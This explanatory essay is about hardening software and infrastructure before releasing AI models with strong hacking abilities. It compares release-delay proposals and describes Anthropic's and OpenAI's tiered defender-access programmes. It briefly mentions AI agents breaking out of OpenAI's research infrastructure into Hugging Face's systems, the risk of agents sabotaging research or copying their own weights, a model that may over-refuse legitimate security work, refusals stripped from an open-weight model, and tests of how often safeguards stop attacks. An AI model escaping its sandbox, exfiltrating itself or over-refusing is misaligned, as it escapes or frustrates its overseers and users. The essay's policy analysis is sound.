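# Hardening the World Before Deploying Highly Capable AI

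## What would it mean to harden the world before deploying a powerful AI?

In computer security, hardening means changing a system so that attacks on it succeed less often or do less damage. This can be anything from installing a software update to cutting a pump controller off from the internet. For decades, attacks were limited mainly by how few people had the skill to carry them out, but language models have begun to remove that limit. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI capabilities would probably advance a great deal within months.

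Developers can respond by giving their strongest models first to the people who defend software and infrastructure, as Anthropic did with its early access programme, Project Glasswing. Or they can go further and hold back wide release until the most important systems are secure. The phrase "harden the world" comes from earlier writing on AI safety. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, Redwood Research's plan for an imaginary AI company, includes the goal to "harden the world against unmitigated AI", meaning AI that other developers build without adequate protections.

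### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for using that flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation, repair, public announcement and deployment, when the fix reaches working machines. CERT/CC notes that in practice these phases can recur or change order.

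For example, there might be a flaw in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the small programs embedded in web pages. A researcher or a model suspects that a certain program will make the browser write to memory it should not touch, and validates the suspicion by writing a short test that crashes the browser on demand. Until someone tells Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the people who could fix it do not know it exists, and an attacker who finds it can use it against every Firefox user.

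The finder then reports the flaw to Mozilla privately. This is called coordinated disclosure, and it is private because publishing a flaw helps attackers if users have no remedy yet, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains. By custom the finder waits up to 90 days before going public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks this custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that nobody else has spotted the same flaw. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a technology executive who does security research as a hobby, pointed an OpenAI model at code he had examined years before. Two hours later he had a flaw that could give an attacker control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it and the maintainers patched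 it, but someone else might have found it the same way.

When Mozilla's engineers fix a flaw in Firefox, they add the patch to the browser's public source code before users receive it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 such fixes and found a median wait of 19 days between public fix and public release. During that wait, an attacker can compare the new code with the old and work back to the flaw, which used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

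Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of that delay remains. For each fix, they gave several models the public code change and copies of Firefox's JavaScript engine from before and after it. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file the engine should not have been able to reach, and if it worked on the old copy but failed on the new one. Mythos Preview produced such an exploit for 8 of the 18 flaws. It built its first in just under an hour, when the release containing the fix was still 18 days away.

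That test ran on the engine alone, without the outer walls of a full browser. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a harder test by the research organisation Epoch AI. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, built one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. A Russian account of the work, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time and Mozilla has since fixed. The danger is real but varies even between two browsers, since the same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of effort.

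A released patch protects a machine only once it is installed. Firefox downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart. Windows fleets on Microsoft's automatic patching service take about a week to offer an update to 90% of their machines, according to Xiao and colleagues, and force a restart only on day 11. Elsewhere the wait is longer, partly because patches can break working systems. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Administrators therefore test patches first, and a hospital or factory may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown to install them.

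Attackers use this interval, because a public patch protects those who install it but also shows attackers how to compromise those who have not. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who began work four days after a security advisory for PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, and compromised the first real victim within four hours of starting. Investigators counted at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries.

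### Four kinds of hardening

Fixing single flaws is the most familiar kind of hardening, and every fix has to make the whole journey just described.

A developer can also remove a whole class of flaw at once. Many of the worst vulnerabilities are memory errors, and programming languages such as Rust prevent most of them by design. Protections in the processor or operating system can block common methods of attack even where the errors remain. Xiao and colleagues consider this more durable than faster patching because it leaves fewer flaws to patch. Still, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in code that accesses hardware directly, which has to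 bypass the language's protections. The model did not manage to build a working exploit from it.

Other measures limit what intruders can reach, on the assumption that some will get in. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recommends isolating networks, giving each user and program only the permissions it needs, and arranging controls so that several must fail before anything catastrophic happens. The PaperCut case illustrates the difference between breaking in and gaining wider control. The attacker broke into 395 organisations but, as far as investigators could tell, gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12.

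Finally, an organisation can prepare to recover quickly. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that a power grid with good fail-safes may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Spare equipment and rehearsed repair plans shorten the outage, though they do not make an attack less likely to succeed. For a hospital or a waterworks, the harm may depend mostly on how long the outage lasts.

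### The steps of deployment

"Deployment" also covers several different acts, and a rule that delays one of them may leave the others untouched.

A new model first runs inside the company that trained it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this step is itself risky, since an AI agent could sabotage research or copy its own parameters out of the company's computers before any customer has seen it. A ban on public release would not have prevented a somewhat similar incident that Brockman describes, in which a group of AI agents broke out through OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

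Next the company may give restricted access to chosen outsiders. PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November 2026, only to approved security researchers. General release through the company's servers lets almost anyone use a model. Because the model stays on machines the company controls, the company can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the service.

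Publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, gives up all of that. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while it kept performing most of its normal tasks.

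### A comparison of two times

Hardening a system before deploying a powerful AI works only if its defenders finish before attackers have the dangerous capability. Otherwise, the system is open to attack from the time attackers have the capability until the defenders finish. Some researchers call the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. Defenders who get the model late have only what is left of that time.

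Suppose a company gives defenders a new model six months before attackers have an equally capable one. A browser vendor needs three weeks to repair the flaws the model finds and update its users' machines, so it would finish with more than five months to spare. A water utility would need two years because it can replace its vulnerable pump controllers only during planned shutdowns. It would still have eighteen months of work left when attackers got their model.

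Holding the model back for another six months would give the vendor time it does not need and leave the utility a year short, even if the delay also held attackers back. Attackers get the capability from whichever source provides it first, which might be this company's release, a rival's, an open-weight model or theft. One company's delay lengthens *A* only if its own model would have been that first source. If delay were the utility's only protection, every developer able to build such a model would have to wait two years, and none could have a copy stolen.

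The utility can work on *H* instead. If it can disconnect the controllers from the internet within four months, it is inside the window, even though every flaw in the controllers remains. But if the controllers share some code with the browser, an attacker can use the vendor's published fix to find a flaw in that code. The utility's window for that flaw then shrinks from six months to the time it takes someone to build an exploit from the patch.

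### Why the order of access matters

It is hard to build a model that can only defend, because defense and attack share most of their steps. A defender has to find a flaw, understand it and trigger it to show that it is real, and an attacker does the same before exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both exploiting and patching flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #173*, argues that a model able to write secure code cannot be kept from revealing insecure code, so no filter will separate the two cleanly.

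The overlap is not quite total. Only a month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had written that their previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. A model can therefore be better at defence than at attack, but in this case the difference lasted only one generation of models.

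If both sides get such a model on the same day, the attacker will usually finish first, because one working exploit is enough and may take only hours. The defender has to validate every serious flaw, repair it, test the fix and install it on every machine. A head start lets defenders do some of that work before attackers have the model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did with earlier tools that find crashes by bombarding programs with random input, but concede that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Experts interviewed for Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) thought that attackers would benefit first and that defenders would take two to three years to catch up.

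### Two different conditions for release

Under a hardening condition, a company does not release a model widely until named outside systems reach a stated level of security. This differs from a safeguard condition, under which the company does not release a model until the model's own protections against misuse or unauthorised action are good enough. People often blur the two by describing any delay for safety as "waiting until it is safe". The distinction follows one in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) between changing an AI capability, or who can get it, and changing the rest of society so that a given capability does less harm.

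The delays that companies have announced are not hardening conditions, though they can look like them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company was holding back general release and limiting its own employees' use while it improved its safeguards, including the classifiers that detect misuse. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training instead. In both accounts, the delay depended on whether the model met a standard, not on the state of the world's hospitals or water systems. Amodei has proposed a law along the same lines that would let the government block a model that failed safety tests, much as aviation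 regulators can ground an aircraft. Even Project Glasswing, whose purpose is to harden outside software, tied the general release of models like Mythos to better safeguards.

The forum post *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* comes closer to making hardening a condition for release. It proposes that defenders with early access report regularly on whether a model seems safe to release, and predicts that they will eventually report few new bugs.

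One condition can be met without the other. A company might build excellent filters while the water utility's controllers stay as weak as before, leaving the utility open to the next model whose developer takes less care. Or the named systems might all be secure while the model still helps with fraud, or with attacks on systems that nobody named. The work also falls to different people, because the company can improve its own classifiers but the utility has to patch its own controllers.

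The gap is widest when a model's weights are open. Users who can remove the model's refusals can undo most of what a safeguard condition was meant to secure, and the utility's protection then depends on how secure its own systems are.

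## Who has proposed that deployment should wait, and for what?

Most proposals to delay AI systems either specify how long the delay should last or leave it open-ended. Very few make release depend on the state of the world's defences.

### A delay on a schedule

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that continued text by predicting the next word. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It published a much smaller version and kept back the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that this would initially limit how many organisations could reproduce the work and give researchers more time to discuss it. The company added that it was not sure the decision was right.

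OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, a plan it called staged release. A model with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, describes the intervals as time to weigh risks and benefits. Meanwhile, outside partners studied the larger versions. A team at Cornell University measured how convincing people found the text, and one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model to produce extremist propaganda. In August OpenAI wrote that it could still change the plan in response to a partner's findings or misuse of the versions already published.

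When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and conceded that determined people could build such a model without its help. By August, it had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI also developed software to detect machine-written text as a defence, but its release schedule did not depend on it. In August it estimated that a useful detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output. The company considered this too low for the detector to be used on its own, but released the model anyway. If release had required effective text detection, the full model would have stayed unpublished.

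Some researchers thought waiting even nine months was too cautious. VentureBeat reported at the time that François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Withholding the model also meant outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results.

The forum post *Staged release* points out that people have since used the term "staged release" more loosely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that a staged release has no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can also end a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

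### A delay so that society can adapt

Bernardi and colleagues gave the wait a clearer purpose in 2024. They describe harm from AI as a chain of steps in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Staged release slows the spread. Adaptation covers everything society can do about the later steps, and they sort these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy.

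In the case of an attack on a power grid, a treaty that makes attackers easier to prosecute is avoidance, because it discourages them from trying. Finding and patching the grid's flaws is defence. Backup power for hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid are remedies. Hardening includes the defence and much of the remedy, but not the treaty, which leaves the grid as weak as it was.

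Bernardi and colleagues doubt that restricting AI can work on its own, because any given capability becomes cheaper to build. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt, but they do not say how much time or what society should have done by then.

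The AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds on the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She separates policies aimed at the frontier, the most capable models at any moment, from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The best model costs more to train each year, so a frontier policy has to cover only a few developers. A fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, costs less each year, so a policy to contain it has to cover more and more people. Preventing misuse means dealing with fixed capabilities, since an old model that can break into the grid stays dangerous until someone secures the grid.

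Suppose such a model costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim would imply. It would cost $10 million after two years and $100,000 after six, which many criminal groups could afford. If somebody publishes the weights, attackers don't need to pay for training.

Toner expects permanent restrictions on AI to become more intrusive and less effective. She compares them to uranium controls in an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could track the large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

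A short delay avoids most of this problem. It lengthens the adaptation buffer, Toner's term for the time before a new capability spreads. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by training infrastructure operators, building the newest models into defensive products or planning for recovery from a large attack. Toner offers these ideas only as a sketch, since she is not a cybersecurity expert.

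Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for a while and delaying open equivalents, which gives defenders more time before attackers catch up. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start work once they see a capability coming. According to Toner, the buffer for AI help with making known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

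This scheme does not make release depend on the defenders' progress. The buffer ends when the capability spreads, and Toner accepts that it may end too soon, especially if AI advances very quickly.

### A delay for some users

Differential access lets a developer give a capability to defenders immediately while delaying it for most other people. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how to do this. Ee and colleagues complain that developers usually consider how people might misuse a capability without asking which defenders could use it safely. Defenders then go without tools that attackers may steal, build for themselves or find in open models.

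The report offers three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer spreads them as widely as possible, perhaps by publishing the weights or paying defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities and gives different users different amounts of help. A large operating-system vendor might get the model with minimal safeguards. A vetted researcher might be able to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get a version that restricts cyber work.
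- **Deny by Default** is for the highest-risk capabilities. Only a few vetted defenders can use them or, in the extreme case, only the developer and governments.

To choose among these, a developer first measures what the model can do. The authors suggest using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0 for no skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer also decides what it wants the programme to achieve, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries. It then rates possible users on how securely they could handle the model and how much of society depends on them.

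These last two ratings can conflict. A hospital matters a great deal but may lack the staff and money to use a powerful model safely. The authors therefore favour software suppliers and security contractors, whose work protects many organisations at once.

They reserve Deny by Default for cases such as a system that finds and exploits flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure stops working. The models that built Firefox exploits from published fixes may already be close to that. One of them, GLM 5.3, has open weights, so nobody can restrict access to it.

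Ee and colleagues also warn that restricting access too tightly could create an "offensive overhang", in which an attacker steals a capability that only a few organisations have and everyone else has to face it unprepared. In a follow-up memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, Christopher Covino and Ee recommend that governments test models, fund defensive research and help hospitals and utilities adopt the tools. They do not recommend blocking releases.

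### Liability for hacked equipment, and an emergency pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather speed up defence than slow down AI. He calls his position d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing more power to a central authority. His examples include indoor air filters and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make. He argues that slowing technology in general may work for a while but not forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

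In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin answers the criticism of his earlier essay that he found most compelling. People in AI safety had told him that his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away. They said human-level AI might instead arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin's first answer is to make the users, suppliers and developers of an AI system legally liable, along with the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, on the way to causing a catastrophe.

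This rule does not require any AI system to wait, but it bears on hardening more directly than the delays do. It would give a water utility with exposed pump controllers a financial reason to protect them before anyone attacked. However, the rule would be hardest on organisations with little money. Ee and colleagues note that water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities often cannot afford even basic security tools, and the threat of a lawsuit would not provide the money for them.

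If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He would use it if nearly superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophe, and he believes a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a century of complacent work. To make the cut possible, new industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorisation each week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own.

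This would be a much stronger delay than holding back a product, since it would also stop most training and most use inside AI companies. But it would last for a set time, and the power grid might be no safer when it ended.

### The nearest thing to a hardening condition

None of these proposals states a full hardening condition. *Asymmetry by Design* comes closest, because under its Manage Access approach more defenders could get the model "as existing vulnerabilities are remediated" and cybersecurity matures.

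Even so, the authors present this as a possibility, not a rule. It would widen access for defenders, not the public, and the authors do not specify which vulnerabilities or how many. A developer could also widen access by adding safeguards that limit what the model will do, but that would be a safeguard condition. The forum proposal for a "Glasswing Standard", by contrast, concerns general release.

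The gap probably exists because, if a condition named every water utility, the slowest one would hold up every developer that had accepted the condition.

### Restriction or resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want much heavier restrictions on who can obtain dangerous AI. They argue that attackers have an enduring advantage against critical infrastructure, whose operators may leave software unpatched for years or decades. Some equipment depends on old software whose maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs such as Chrome are in a better position. Their general rule is to spread technologies that favour defence and restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe.

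They base their proposals on the control of nuclear materials. Governments would license and track advanced AI chips, which could report their location and shut down if smuggled. AI companies would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, although the authors think keeping out a rival superpower is unrealistic. Companies would also filter requests and check customers' identities. The authors favour an international ban on publishing the weights of models above certain danger thresholds, but their example is a model with expert skill in virology, not one that can hack.

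They call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and value the time it gives policymakers to make society more resilient, but they give no date or test for ending the restrictions. That may be why Toner reads them, not quite accurately, as wanting to prevent access indefinitely.

Their evidence about infrastructure is a problem for both sides. If an operator needs ten years to replace old software, a buffer of a year or two is too short to finish the work. But if the capability gets cheaper as fast as Toner expects, restrictions will not stay effective for ten years either.

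Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put resilience first. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may sell. They judge how extraordinary a restriction is by how far it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause those harms, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

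They argue that such restrictions would have to keep growing. Nuclear controls work, to some extent, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. A government determined to stop the spread might therefore end up requiring approval for every release, restricting open weights and controlling where researchers travel. They also note that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer, but that encryption later made online banking possible.

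Instead, Kapoor and Narayanan would pay more people to find and report flaws, and use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws, and that these tools became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them. This is good evidence about finding flaws but weaker evidence about exploiting them, because the older tools typically report a crash and leave a person to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview can often turn the crash into an attack itself.

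The authors expect the change to cause some pain. They remember when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. But open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the authors think a restriction can gain a few months at most. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far. That weakens their case against delay, because a few extra months would help a hospital more if it has not yet started to prepare.

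### What each proposal would hold back

| Proposal | What waits | For how long | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release, OpenAI | The larger versions of one model | Nine months | The company's schedule, unless partners' findings or misuse changed it |
| Societal adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues | Wider access to frontier models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Adaptation buffer, Toner | Wide availability of a dangerous capability | Briefly, perhaps a year or two | The capability spreads anyway |
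| Manage Access, Ee and colleagues | Fuller access for less trusted or less capable users | Open-ended, with regular review | Possibly the repair of existing flaws, or better safeguards |
| Deny by Default, Ee and colleagues | Access for all but a few defenders | Open-ended | No set condition, though safeguards could make the model less dangerous |
| Glasswing Standard, forum post | General release | No fixed period | Early users report that release seems safe |
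| Liability for hacked equipment, Buterin | Nothing | No wait | Does not apply |
| Emergency pause, Buterin | 90% to 99% of the world's available computing power | One to two years | The period runs out |
| Nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue actors' access to chips, weights and dangerous capabilities | Not permanent, but no date | Not stated |
| Resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan | Nothing by extraordinary order, though short limits on access may help | A few months at most | Open models catch up |

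## How have AI companies given defenders first access?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that build or maintain widely used software. OpenAI had been running a looser scheme since February, in which defenders who verified their identity met fewer refusals. Both companies have since changed their rules several times, and the two programmes have become more similar.

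### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named twelve launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Participants could run it on their own code and on open-source code, search finished programs for flaws without seeing the source, and do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

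Anthropic paid for much of the early work, promising up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of roughly $2 million per participant. Afterwards participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups, with $1.5 million going to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest to two security projects through the Linux Foundation.

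Anthropic asked little of its partners in return for access. They would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", and the announcement set no deadline for them to fix what they found. Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had largely missed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the new group included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model. Anthropic estimated that,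 for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way favours suppliers over the places they supply, because a company that makes controllers for thousands of waterworks might qualify but a single waterworks almost never would.

Demand for early access far exceeded supply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it.

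### What ended the wait after 63 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it had announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a model of the same class with most of its cyber functions blocked. Anthropic kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for approved organisations. (Days later it suspended both models in response to a US government directive, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes.)

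So the 63 days measure how long the public waited for a Mythos-class model, but they are a poor measure of how long defenders alone had its hacking ability. Lead time also varied widely between defenders. Many of the launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, while the water and healthcare organisations that joined on 2 June had seven days before Fable 5 came out.

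In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it would make one generally available once it had developed them. On 2 June it repeated that the safeguards did not yet exist, and explained that they were hard to make both strong and precise because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. It released Fable 5 a week later.

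The most likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted a less precise filter, since a filter is much easier to build if it is allowed to block some honest users. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work.

Anthropic's test for releasing Fable 5 did not consider how secure the world's software was. By Anthropic's May update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported to them. Maintainers customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw, so the deadline for one reported on 7 April would have been 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5's public release. In October, when it launched a new programme called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently,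 so a rule requiring hardening before release would still have kept Fable 5 from the public.

Anthropic's choice is defensible if the filters work, since a model that refuses to attack a hospital leaves the hospital no worse off. But the choice relies almost entirely on the filters, and not at all on the repairs that Glasswing was created to speed up.

### Anthropic's programme since the summer

In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through other products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting users talk to the model directly, because a malicious user can then steer it. A user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code without being able to ask it for an exploit.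 Anthropic also put $35 million in credits into a fund for organisations that help secure open-source software.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security staff. The merged program has three tiers. Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and attacking systems with permission. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test things like power grids and flight systems, and existing Glasswing members moved into it. Everyone else uses models that "block most cyber work" (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026) but still review code and patch known flaws.

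Anthropic tested each set of safeguards by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-step attacks, five times each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request for a user with no approval. Under Defense Access, the level most approved defenders have, they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

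The checks get stricter too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in force in December 2026. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also use multi-factor login and, at least every seven days, replace the keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December it must stop using long-lived keys and adopt a form of login that a fake website cannot capture. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days.

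Red Team Access is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 people. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with professional certificates. Specialized Access covers up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. In all tiers, Anthropic records what users do so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage.

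Some applicants will be rejected however well they document themselves. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these organisations might pass the capability on. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access.

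Access has widened well beyond the twelve launch partners. A freelance bug hunter with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply to use a Mythos model, though usually at their own expense.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI was the first to announce a plan, in December 2025. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) promised qualifying defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities, but said the company had not decided where the boundaries should lie. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber the following February, offering individuals an automated identity check and giving a limited set of organisations models that refused less.

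In April OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had adjusted for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when Anthropic had admitted about fifty organisations. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview.

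TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* explains that OpenAI now uses Trusted Access to decide who can join a wider programme called Daybreak. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, which work differently from Anthropic's. OpenAI normally screens requests with filters outside the model and also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters, while Daybreak Red gives the user a different model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

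The second barrier matters far more for offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 1.5% of them with both barriers in place and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, complied with 95%. The test did not measure the quality of the work. On another internal test, where models had to find flaws in code and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than the general model, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. A defender who only wants to find and fix flaws may lose little by staying on Blue.

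OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their use and has them attest that their work is authorised. Since 1 September it has required individual users to log in with a physical security key.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised attacks |
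| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, testing patches, with a general model |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Exploit work and authorised attacks, with a specially trained model |

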